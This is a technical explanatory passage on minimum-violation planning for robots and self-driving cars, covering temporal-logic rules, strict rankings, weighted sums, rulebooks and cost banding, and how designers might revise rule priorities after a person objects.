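# Changing rule priorities in minimum-violation planning after a person objects

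## How an agent plans when its rules conflict

Minimum-violation planning is a way for a robot or software agent to decide what to do when it cannot keep all of its rules. A designer writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time, and fixes how much each rule matters. A planner then searches for the course of action that breaks the rules least. Much of the work concerns self-driving cars, because traffic rules so often get in each other's way, but researchers have also applied the method to household and service robots that have to respect moral and social norms. ("Norm" and "rule" are interchangeable words here.)

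The designer judges how much each rule matters, and the people who live with the agent may disagree. When someone sees what the agent did and objects that a different rule should have come first, the designer has to work out how to change the priorities in response, and whether the new priorities would produce acceptable behaviour in situations that person never considered.

### The shopping robot

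*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a planning problem small enough to solve by hand. A robot is shopping for its owner in a store that sells one pair of glasses and one watch, and the owner wants both. The robot has a rule to bring out everything the owner wants, but it can afford only one item. It could physically leave with goods it has not paid for, but a higher-priority rule forbids stealing.

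To give these rules to a planner, the designer has to state when they apply. "The robot is holding the watch" is true at some moments and false at others, and plain propositional logic has no way to express which moments matter. Linear temporal logic, usually shortened to LTL, adds four operators for this:

- Always, written G. G φ is true if φ holds now and at every later step. If G ¬holding(watch) is true at the start of the visit, the robot never has the watch in its hand. (The sign ¬ means "not".)
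- Eventually, written F. F φ is true if φ holds now or at some later step. F bought(glasses) is true of any visit in which the robot pays for the glasses, early or late.
- Next, written X. X φ is true if φ holds one step from now. When the robot reaches for the glasses, X holding(glasses) is true.
- Until, written U. φ U ψ is true if ψ comes true at some step and φ holds at every step before that.

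With o standing for an item and ∧ for "and", the ban on stealing and the errand look like this:

G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

F (leave ∧ holding(o))

In words, the robot never leaves while holding an item it has not bought, and at some step it leaves while holding the item. A designer who tried to ban theft by writing that the robot does not leave until it has bought the glasses would accidentally require a purchase, because the operator "until" means that its second half must eventually come true. A robot that walked out empty-handed would break this rule without having stolen anything.

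A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a plan produces. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) returns to the same shop, and its trajectories end when the robot has left the store. Suppose the robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. After the first action it is holding something unpaid, but this doesn't break the ban on stealing because it isn't leaving yet, and it has paid by the time it leaves. It never holds the watch, so it obeys the ban for both items. It completes the errand only for the glasses.

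That one failure gives the trajectory a violation cost of 1. A violation cost is a non-negative number that measures how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, and it is zero if the trajectory keeps the rule. Here it is the number of items for which the formula fails, while other systems use seconds or metres.

Each rule also has a priority level and a weight. Satisfying rules on a lower level, however many, can't make up for violating one on a higher level. Within a level, the agent can trade one rule off against another, and the weights determine how much each violation counts. Kasenberg and colleagues put the ban on stealing on level 1 and the errand on level 0, where a larger number means higher priority.

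The table applies these definitions to everything the robot could do. It is a fresh calculation, not a copy of one in either paper.

| What the robot does | Items taken without paying (level 1) | Wanted items not brought out (level 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one item and leaves with it | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Never leaves the shop | 0 | 2 |
| Buys one item, takes the other unpaid | 1 | 0 |
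| Takes one item unpaid, leaves the other behind | 1 | 1 |
| Takes both items unpaid | 2 | 0 |

The planner compares level 1 first, which rules out every plan that involves theft, including the two that would have completed the errand. Among the remaining plans, buying one item costs 1 on level 0 and the others cost 2, so the robot buys one item and leaves. The rules don't determine which item, because buying the glasses and buying the watch rank equally. The example assumes that the robot took the glasses.

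The weights don't affect this result because each level holds a single rule. They would matter if both rules were on the same level. The penalty for buying one item and leaving the other would then be the errand's weight, and the penalty for buying one and stealing the other would be the theft rule's weight. The robot would therefore steal if the errand's weight were greater than the theft rule's.

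The two rules also don't fully determine what the robot does. A robot that picked up the glasses and put them down forty times before paying would have the same violation costs as one that went straight to the till. Kasenberg and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that adding a small constant penalty per action, with lower priority than all the rules, selects the shortest visit among those with equal violation costs.

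### What counts as a conflict

No row of the table has a zero in both columns because the robot cannot buy both items, which is the only plan that would produce two zeros. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability that the agent obeys all its norms at once is zero. The shop example meets this definition.

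*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives an older definition, taken from the philosopher Lou Goble, in which φ and ψ conflict when both are obligatory but they are not possible together. The two definitions agree for the shopping robot, but they can differ when there are more than two rules. Suppose the robot carried a credit card, and staying within a budget were a third rule instead of a physical limit. It could bring both items honestly by overspending, bring both within budget by stealing, or stay honest and within budget by bringing only one. The robot can follow any two of the rules together, but not all three. The probability definition covers this case directly, while Goble's applies to pairs, so someone would first have to combine two of the rules into one.

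The probability definition also covers a single rule that is impossible to follow in the agent's environment. One of Kasenberg and Scheutz's examples is a vacuum-cleaning robot whose only norm is that all rooms are always clean. The robot cannot fully satisfy this norm because a person keeps making messes and its battery keeps running down.

Whether rules conflict depends on circumstances as well as on their wording. In the one-item version of the 2020 shop example, a robot with enough money picks up the item, buys it and leaves, keeping both rules. If it has no money, the same two formulas conflict, and the robot leaves with nothing. A designer who tested the robot only with enough money would miss the conflict and never see the priorities affect its behavior.

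### Why a planner with hard constraints has no answer

The older way to plan with temporal logic treats every rule as a hard constraint. The planner joins all the formulas with "and" and looks for a trajectory that satisfies the joined formula. In the shop it finds none, so the robot stays where it is and the owner gets neither item, which is one of the bad outcomes in the table. The planner can't rank buying one item above buying neither, because the joined formula is false in both cases.

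Planning with probabilities does not resolve a conflict by itself. When actions have uncertain results, a planner can look for the behaviour most likely to satisfy all the rules. But when the rules conflict, that probability is zero whatever the agent does, so every behaviour is equally good by this standard, as Kasenberg and Scheutz observe. For example, buying the glasses ranks no higher than stealing both items.

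Rewording the rules can prevent some conflicts. If the owner had asked for "as much as you can pay for" instead of "everything", there would have been no conflict, and for two rules and one shop that is probably the better engineering. This gets harder as rules are added. Ten rules make 45 pairs, each of which may conflict in some circumstances and not in others, and groups of three or more can conflict too. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) calls it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination of conflicting requirements beforehand, which is why planners usually resolve such conflicts as they arise. A survey, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), likewise treats it as generally infeasible to guarantee all the rules under all conditions.

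In *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020) found a conflict between Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a road with such a line, a car behind a badly parked vehicle has to pass with less than a metre's gap, cross the line or wait, unless the lane is wide enough for both vehicles and the gap.

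### The least bad plan

One group of collaborators, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed minimum-violation planning in three 2013 papers. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) objected that existing methods find a strategy that satisfies the specification if there is one and "report failure otherwise". A human driver, by contrast, crosses into the other lane to get round a parked car, because avoiding a collision matters more to her than staying in lane. Tůmová and colleagues therefore gave each formula a reward, which the robot earns if its trajectory satisfies the formula, and looked for the trajectory with the largest total reward.

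Suitable rewards can rank the rules strictly. With three rules worth 4, 2 and 1, keeping the top rule always beats keeping both of the others, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. Doubling the reward at each higher rank works for any number of rules.

Rewards of this kind are all or nothing, so they can give the same score to a partly completed errand and one not done at all. In the shop example, suppose obeying the ban on stealing earns 2 and completing the errand, "leave with everything", earns 1. A robot that buys one item and a robot that leaves with nothing both earn 2, because neither steals and neither brings out everything. (This is again a calculation from the definitions; the 2013 paper doesn't include the shop example.) Splitting the errand into one rule per item breaks the tie, and so does counting the missing items, as in the 2019 version. How finely the designer measures a violation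 can therefore decide the plan even when the order of the rules stays the same.

The two companion papers measured violations by degree. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) considered a robot that must break some safety rule for a while to reach its goal. Their algorithm finds a plan that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest time. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to vehicles that move continuously, and tested it in simulation and on an autonomous vehicle. Their method still returns a trajectory that keeps every rule whenever one exists.

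Wongpiromsarn and colleagues see the main advantage of minimum-violation planning in situations that nobody modelled. A planner that relies on assumptions about how other drivers behave may have no valid trajectory left when one of them behaves differently. A minimum-violation planner returns the safest trajectory among those it has constructed, provided at least one of them reaches the goal. The safest of a poor set can still be bad, and the researchers stress that the set has to be rich. In their simulated version of the parked-car problem, avoiding collisions came first and staying on the road second, while the clearance rule and the lane rule shared the third level with equal weights. The resulting path obeyed the top two rules and violated the third level to some extent.

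Researchers are still actively developing the approach. Halder and colleagues open their 2026 paper with an example that is again a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. The candidate trajectory that makes the most progress avoids collisions but never returns to the car's lane, so it ranks below one that makes similar progress and eventually returns.

### The owner objects

All of these systems need someone to set the priorities before the agent acts, and the planning does not test whether that person set them well. Suppose the shopping robot comes home with the glasses, and the owner says that getting both items should have counted for more. The robot made no mistake by its own ordering, and it can explain which rules the alternatives would have broken, but it cannot use the owner's reply. Kasenberg and colleagues end the 2019 paper by calling their work an early step towards systems that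 update their understanding of the rules' relative importance through conversation with people.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot shows why the update is harder than it sounds. The robot has four norms with weights attached: keep the rooms clean (1), do not interrupt people who are speaking (5), do not get damaged (200), and do not let humans come to harm (40,000). Costs that lie in the future shrink by one per cent per time step. There is broken glass on the floor of one room, and in the other room a person is probably on the phone. The paper compares three courses of action:

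- Ignoring the glass costs at least 5,001 for a single time step. The person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in, which contributes 5,000, and the dirty floor adds 1.
- Vacuuming it up costs 200, because the glass damages the robot.
- Warning the person and then leaving the glass where it is costs 103.96. Of this, 3.96 is for the likely interruption and 100 is for a floor that stays dirty for ever.

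The robot therefore interrupts the call. If the person on the phone objects that interruptions should count for more, raising their weight from 5 to 10, or even to 50, doesn't change what the robot does. A calculation from the paper's figures, counting only these three courses of action, puts the threshold at about 126. Above that, the robot stops interrupting and instead vacuums up the glass, damaging itself, which the person may not have wanted either. The objection didn't specify how much more interruptions should count or what the robot should have done instead.

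Improving the agent after a complaint like this takes several steps. Someone first has to choose the form of the ordering, since a strict ranking, a set of weights and a ranking with gaps allow different corrections. The planner has to measure violations and compute a plan under that ordering, and do so again whenever the ordering changes. Someone then has to interpret the objection. The shopping robot's owner may mean that the errand should outrank the ban on stealing, but may instead have wanted the watch rather than the glasses, which neither rule covers, or may believe there was enough money for both. If the complaint is about priorities, someone has to turn it into a specific change to the ranks or weights and decide how widely the change should apply. The edited ordering then needs testing in other shops, with different goods and sums of money, because the agent will apply it there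 too.

Finally, someone has to decide who may change the rules' priorities. The owner sent the robot out, but the shopkeeper bears the loss if the ban on stealing gets a lower priority.

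## Choosing between strict ranking, weights and partial ranking

When the shopping robot's owner says that getting both items should have counted for more, the designer's options depend on how the robot stores its priorities. If it stores a strict ranking of rules, the designer can swap two of them. If it stores weights, the designer can raise one, but has to decide by how much. If it stores a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of rules unordered, the designer may be able to respond by ordering one of those pairs without reversing any earlier decision.

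The conflict in Singapore's driving handbooks, between leaving a one-metre gap and not crossing a solid double white line, is a convenient test case. Suppose that a car staying in its lane passes the parked vehicle with only 0.4 metres to spare, which is 0.6 metres too little. Each metre by which it crosses the line adds a metre to the gap. If it crosses by t metres, the line rule has a violation cost of t and the gap rule has a violation cost of 0.6 − t. (The figures for this car are a made-up illustration.)

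### Four kinds of ordering

A strict ranking puts all the rules in order, from most to least important. The violation costs of trajectory x, in that order, are r₁(x), r₂(x) and so on. Trajectory x beats trajectory y if x has the lower cost on the first rule where their costs differ. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way. With the line rule first, the car doesn't cross the line and passes with a gap of 0.4 metres. With the gap rule first, it crosses the line by the full 0.6 metres.

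A person can rank rules by saying which matters more, without giving numbers, but the ranking can't express how much more it matters. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme test of the planner used by nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. The researchers made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When one rule covered all collisions and measured the expected speed of impact, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving left more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. Under a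 strict ranking, it would do the same however much faster the impact was.

A weighted sum multiplies each cost by a weight and adds the results:

W(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …

The planner chooses the trajectory with the smallest W. The ratio of two weights sets the trade-off between their rules, so if the line rule has weight 2 and the gap rule weight 1, a metre over the line is as bad as two metres of missing gap. A ranking can't express this kind of trade-off. But a list of weights doesn't show which rules must never give way, because that depends on the size of the costs in each situation, as it did for the vacuum robot that interrupted a phone call. Weights also depend on units. If an engineer starts recording the gap in centimetres but keeps the weights at 2 and 1, the gap cost becomes 100 times larger, and a car that previously stayed in its lane will cross the line.

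The shopping robot combines strict ranking and weights by ranking its priority levels and weighting the rules within each level. In the version defined by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the planner adds up the weighted rule violations on each level and compares trajectories by their totals on the top level first, moving down a level only when they tie. The time taken to reach the goal comes last, so it only decides between trajectories that tie on every level. Moving a rule up one level is a bigger change than any increase in its weight, because violations on its old level can no longer outweigh it.

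The fourth scheme is the rulebook, which Censi and colleagues introduced in the same paper. A rulebook doesn't have to order every pair of rules. One rule may outrank the other, the two may have equal rank, or they may be unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank, and the safety of property and the safety of animals are unranked relative to each other.

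In a rulebook, trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse than y, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. If x is at least as good as y but the reverse is not true, x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable. Censi and colleagues proved that these preferences are never circular, and that two trajectories are equivalent only if they violate each rule to the same degree. When every pair of rules is ranked, the comparison reduces to the strict ranking above.

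Equal rank doesn't by itself allow trade-offs. Wongpiromsarn and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both describe weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank, but the comparison between plans contains no weights. A plan that does worse on one rule can be preferred only if it does better on a higher-ranked rule, so a gain on one rule can't make up for a loss on another of equal rank. To obtain a weighted sum, the designer has to merge the equal-ranked rules into a single rule, a·r₁ + b·r₂, with positive a and b. Censi and colleagues did this for a car that had to change lanes before a junction while a stationary vehicle was in the way. They merged a penalty for changing lanes too close to the junction with a penalty for turning, and the car's path depended on the weight they gave the turning penalty.

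### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate unranked rules with a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a ends at the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past it inside the lane. Trajectories c and d cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, but d is longer. In the table, 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Clearance | Lane keeping | Path length |
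|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | third shortest |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Clearance and lane keeping fall between them and are not ranked against each other.

Trajectory b is better than a because it does worse only on path length and does better on blockage, which ranks higher. Trajectory c is also better than a. It does worse on lane crossing and length, but better on blockage, which ranks above both. It is also better than d, because it is shorter and the two tie on everything else.

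Trajectories b and c are incomparable. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Only a better result on blockage could outweigh either loss, but neither trajectory is blocked. The same reasoning makes b and d incomparable. The rulebook therefore leaves two best trajectories, b and c.

Ranking the two unranked rules, lane keeping and clearance, settles the choice. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, measuring clearance by how many metres the car fell short of the required distance. The car stayed in its lane and passed too close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping came first, and it crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first.

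Suppose the car took c and a passenger objects that it should have stayed in its lane. If the designer had left lane keeping and clearance unranked, they can add the priority without contradicting anything in the rulebook, and b and c both remain better than a. If the designer had already ranked clearance first, they would have to reverse that decision to act on the objection.

Trajectory c matches d on three rules and is shorter, so it beats d under every ranking of these four rules and every set of positive weights. A passenger who still prefers d must care about something that none of the rules measures, and the designer would have to add a rule or change how an existing one measures violations.

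### When weights can reproduce a ranking

Standard optimisers minimise a single number, but a strict ranking compares plans using a list of costs. In their 2026 paper, Halder and colleagues show how to use weights to combine the list into one number while preserving the ranking, provided the costs are whole numbers with known maximums. A designer can then keep the strict ranking and use a standard optimiser.

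In the overtaking scene, avoiding collisions comes first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The collision cost is 0 or 1, the progress cost ranges from 0 to 6 and the lane cost from 0 to 3. Their weights are 32, 4 and 1, respectively.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
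| e | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The totals put the trajectories in the same order as the strict ranking, from b down to d. They would do so for any trajectories, because violations of lower rules can never add up to one step on a higher rule. Lane violations can add at most 3 to the total, less than the 4 for a single step on the progress rule. Progress and lane violations together can add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, less than the 32 for a collision. The rewards of 4, 2 and 1 in the 2013 planning work follow the same principle for rules that a trajectory either keeps or breaks.

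A collision weight of 28 would also be enough. Halder and colleagues use powers of two because a computer can then store each cost in its own group of binary digits and read the costs back from the total. Each weight depends on the ranges of the rules below it, so whoever changes the order has to recompute the weights.

The method fails when costs can take any value. For example, two trajectories might have costs (3, 1) and (3 + δ, 0) under two rules, where δ is a small positive number. The first trajectory is better under the strict ranking, but it has the lower weighted sum only if w₁δ is greater than w₂, so the first weight must be more than 1/δ times the second. If δ is 0.001, the ratio has to exceed 1,000. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no finite ratio is large enough for every pair of trajectories.

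No formula that combines two continuous costs into a single score can reproduce a strict ranking for every pair of costs. Suppose one did. For each value t of the first cost, the scores of (t, 0) and (t, 1) would be the ends of an interval on the number line, and the intervals for different values of t would not overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers t than fractions. Halder and colleagues give this as one of their two reasons for converting continuous costs to whole numbers.

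A planner doesn't need the whole order, though. It only needs the best trajectory, and for some problems finite weights are enough to find it. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out the condition for convex problems. In a convex problem, any blend of two possible trajectories is also possible, and the blend never costs more than the corresponding average of the two costs. (MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few seconds ahead and replans many times a second.) Their planner minimises

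J + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where Vᵢ is the total violation on priority level i and J measures performance, such as how closely the car keeps to its desired speed.

Each possible trajectory can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its violations and its J. In a convex problem, these points and all points worse on every coordinate form a region without dents. A set of weights determines the tilt of a flat sheet that touches this region from below. The strict ranking's choice is among the minimisers of the weighted sum exactly when the sheet touches the region at that choice. If the constraints are linear and each penalty grows in proportion to the violation, a linear program (a routine kind of optimisation) can check whether given weights meet this condition.

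One of their worked examples has two quantities, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 10. The first rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8 and the second is z₁ ≤ 3. Performance improves by 2 for each unit of z₁ and by 1 for each unit of z₂. Under the ranking, the best choice is z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 5, which satisfies both rules. From there, raising z₂ by one unit gains 1 and breaks the first rule by 1, so the first rule's weight must be at least 1. Raising z₁ by one unit and lowering z₂ by one unit also gains 1 and breaks the second rule by 1, so the second rule's weight must also be at least 1. Any weights of 1 or more give the same choice as the ranking, although at exactly 1 other choices tie with it. The first rule needs no larger weight than the second, because each weight only has to offset the performance gained by breaking its rule.

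The line rule and the gap rule conflict when the car passes the parked vehicle, so the line rule needs the larger weight if it is to come first. A weight of 1.01 against 1 is enough, because each metre over the line adds exactly one metre of gap. In general, the ratio of the first rule's weight to the second's must exceed the reduction in the second rule's violation for each unit of violation of the first.

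The shape of the penalty also matters. Many engineers square both costs because squares are smooth and easy to optimise. The car then minimises w₁t² + w₂(0.6 − t)², and it crosses the line by 0.6 × w₂/(w₁ + w₂) metres. Equal weights give 30 centimetres. If the line rule's weight is 100 times the other, the car still crosses by about 6 millimetres, and no finite weight reduces this to zero. More generally, Hajieghrary and colleagues proved that, under their regularity conditions, squared penalties leave a small violation at every finite weight if performance or a lower-priority rule conflicts with a rule that the ranking would keep. The violation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the weight. Squared costs don't suit someone who wants a ranking, but someone who thinks the car should compromise needs them or something similar.

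Hajieghrary and colleagues also calculated suitable weights for recorded driving scenes, using a rulebook of 25 rules on three levels: safety, law and comfort. Engineers usually set such weights far apart, and the researchers themselves normally used 1,000, 100 and 10. The calculation succeeded for eleven kinds of scene. In nine of them, the calculated weights were nearly equal, at about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. In the other two, they were 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1. This is weaker evidence for equal weights than it seems, because the method chooses a point in the middle of the weights that work. In three of the nine cases, that point was the midpoint of the whole range searched, which means many unequal weights would also have worked.

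The weights also went out of date quickly. In samples taken 2.5 seconds apart, no single set of weights reproduced the ranking throughout any of the 14 kinds of scene examined. Weights calculated at one moment worked at another moment in the same kind of scene in 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, the typical set of weights failed by the next sample, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The likely reason is that the set of rules constraining the car changed between consecutive samples in 140 of 143 cases.

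It isn't clear how much this affects the driving itself. In simulation, the calculated weights did better than the usual ones in five kinds of scene, worse in four and equally well in two. But it does matter for objections, because if a person says that one rule should come first and the designer tunes a weight until the planner makes the right choice in that incident, the new weight may fail to put that rule first a fraction of a second later.

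### Differences too small to matter

Halder and colleagues also object to strict ranking itself. Under a strict ranking, a trajectory with a cost of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2. A difference of 0.001 on the first rule, which may be smaller than the error in the car's sensors, outweighs a difference of 98 on the second. When costs are continuous, exact ties are rare except at zero, so lower rules may hardly ever affect the result once a higher rule is broken.

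Their remedy is to group costs into bands. Zero violation has its own band, and the designer sets thresholds that divide the rest. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could fall in the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. The planner ranks trajectories by band number, so two trajectories in the same band tie and the planner compares them on the next rule. The whole-number costs in the overtaking table are band numbers.

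Banding can reverse a comparison. In the overtaking scene, c makes slightly more progress than a, so a strict ranking on the raw costs puts c ahead. With banding, both progress costs fall in the band from 5 to 7 and tie, so a wins because it violates the lane rule less. On the raw costs, c would also beat b, because c makes the most progress of all the trajectories that avoid a collision. The table lists b as the best trajectory only because someone decided that these differences in progress were too small to count.

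Small differences still matter at the edge of a band. With a threshold at 7, costs of 6.999 and 7.001 fall in different bands, so a difference of 0.002 decides the comparison. Narrower bands make each jump between bands less serious but create more edges.

Halder and colleagues tested the effect of band width on a simple system with eight ranked rules in 10,000 random scenarios. The more bands they used, the closer the result came to that of the raw ranking. In one example with five bands per rule, the banded planner broke the second rule more than it had to, which let it keep the third rule, while the planner using the raw ranking could not. The researchers count the extra violation as an error. But a designer who introduced bands to stop tiny differences from deciding everything might welcome this result, and very narrow bands would bring that problem back. The experiment can't settle how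 wide the bands should be, because someone has to decide what size of difference matters for each rule.

It may seem simpler to do without fixed bands and treat any two costs as tied if they are close enough. This can produce a circle. Suppose differences of up to 0.5 on the first rule count as ties, and three trajectories have these costs:

| Trajectory | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
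| p | 1.0 | 3 |
| q | 1.4 | 2 |
| r | 1.8 | 1 |

Trajectory q beats p because they count as tied on the first rule and q is better on the second. Trajectory r beats q for the same reason. But p beats r because it is better by 0.8 on the first rule, a difference too large to ignore. Each trajectory therefore loses to another, and none is best. Fixed bands avoid this cycle because each trajectory keeps the same band number in every comparison.

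Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*. They considered a definition that ignores small relative differences on a high-priority rule, but found that it breaks a consistency property their search algorithm relies on. The definition they adopted keeps this property, but with a tolerance of 10 per cent it treats costs of (1, 1,000,000) and (1.001, 1) as equivalent. The rejected definition prefers the second, as most people would.

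Wongpiromsarn uses a single threshold for each rule and counts any risk below it as zero. In his example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom might step into the road. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone, the best trajectory keeps the car at the same speed in the middle of the lane. If not, the car moves one metre out of its lane when the lane-keeping threshold allows that, and otherwise brakes to a stop. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so a passenger who dislikes the hard braking and asks for a different ranking may instead disagree with a threshold.

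### Compromises that weights cannot reach

One of engineers' two main complaints about weighted sums is the work of tuning them. In their review of earlier research, Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario, easy to misinterpret and often in need of rescaling. In *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, Halder, Christ and Althoff (2023) argue for ranking with the example of a car that is waiting at a red light and blocking an emergency vehicle. The car can make way by deliberately crossing the light. They want the designer to rank general principles and let the ranking determine the manoeuvre, instead of judging which manoeuvre suits each scenario. This makes the system easier to explain, but most people's objections start from a particular manoeuvre rather than a principle.

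The second complaint is that no weights can select some reasonable trajectories. Suppose three options have violation scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules. The middle option is a fair compromise, and neither of the others beats it on both rules. With equal weights of 1, its total is 12 and the others' totals are 10. Unequal weights make one of the outer options even better relative to the middle one. So no weights select the compromise, and neither does a strict ranking, which always picks one of the outer options.

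*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2024) shows that this happens in ordinary route planning. A robot has to get past two obstacles, and its designer wants a route that is short but stays well away from them. Many routes balance these two goals differently, but a weighted sum finds only a few of them, however finely the designer adjusts the weights.

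Their alternative judges each trajectory by its largest weighted cost instead of the total. In the example with three options, the compromise then wins under equal weights, with a score of 6 against 10 for the others. With a small additional term to break ties, every trajectory that no other trajectory beats outright wins under some choice of weights. However, Wilde and colleagues prove that finding the best route through a network by this measure is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. A strict ranking can also select the compromise if it includes a threshold. If the first 6 units of cost on the first rule count as zero, the first two options tie on that rule, and (6, 6) wins on the second.

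Weighted sums remain popular partly because, as Wilde and colleagues point out, their linear form allows efficient methods both for planning and for learning from people's feedback. This helps a system that has to learn from objections. But if a person wants a compromise like (6, 6), a system that uses a weighted sum of those two costs cannot learn to choose it, however much feedback it gets.

### More than one best trajectory

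Partial ranking doesn't force people to decide questions they haven't considered, which matters more as the number of rules grows. Censi and colleagues said in 2019 that nuTonomy's production system had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Sorting 200 rules into twelve groups reduces the number of pairs to compare from 19,900 rule pairs to 66 group pairs.

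A partial ranking may leave the planner with several best trajectories and no basis for choosing between them. In the obstacle example there are two. For the car passing the parked vehicle there are infinitely many, because if the line and gap rules are unranked, every crossing distance from 0 to 0.6 metres is incomparable with every other. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues note that the number of best routes on a road network can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Their algorithm runs up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods and returns a smaller set in which every best route has an approximately equivalent substitute, but the planner still needs a way to choose one route from that set.

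Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory improves on a best one under some rule, it must do worse under a rule that isn't lower in priority. The designer can therefore always give a reason for the chosen trajectory, so the choice isn't completely arbitrary. In the obstacle example, the reason is lane keeping for b and clearance for c. But these reasons justify the two trajectories equally well, so the designer can't use them to explain to a passenger why the car took one and not the other.

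Censi and colleagues have developers fill the remaining gaps until the order is complete. They also argue that some priorities, especially those concerning safety and liability, should be set in public regulations rather than by engineers alone. Manufacturers could then settle the rest as implementation details. A finished ranking doesn't show which priorities were publicly agreed and which were left to developers, so storing the agreed rulebook separately from the defaults that complete it would help a designer who expects objections. When a passenger objects that the car should have stayed in its lane, the designer can see whether clearance ranked above lane-keeping because a regulator required it or because a developer had to choose some order.

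## Measuring violations and computing the plan

If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, as the passenger asks, the car's next move still depends on how the designer measures a violation of each rule, because the planner compares how badly each plan violates the rules. Under the same priorities, a quick swerve across the road is a smaller violation than a long drift of a few centimetres if the lane rule counts the seconds spent over the line, but a larger one if it measures the greatest distance over the line.

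### Steps, objects and distances

Kasenberg and Scheutz measure violations in time steps. At each step their agent either keeps a norm or suspends it, and each suspension adds the norm's weight to the violation cost. This cost is the total for the steps one would have to delete for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy the formula. In one scenario, the vacuum robot finds a puddle that would damage it but dries up by itself in three steps. With the weights and the one per cent discount given earlier, the violation cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 for leaving the floor wet for three steps and 200 for vacuuming up the puddle, so the robot waits.

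The discount keeps the total finite when a norm stays broken forever, but it also gives later violations less weight. A violation 69 steps from now counts half as much as one now, and interrupting someone (weight 5) 161 steps from now counts less than a dirty floor does now. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting debatable, but they also see problems with the alternatives. Planning only up to a fixed horizon is just as short-sighted, and averaging violations over an infinite future gives temporary ones no weight at all.

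Deleting steps suits rules about what must always hold. It can't repair a broken "eventually" rule, because if the robot never leaves the shop with the watch, no deletion will produce a step at which it does. Counting objects, as in the shopping robot's errand, works better. In violation enumeration language, which Kasenberg and colleagues use for that robot's rules, angle brackets in front of a formula mark the variable to be counted:

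⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

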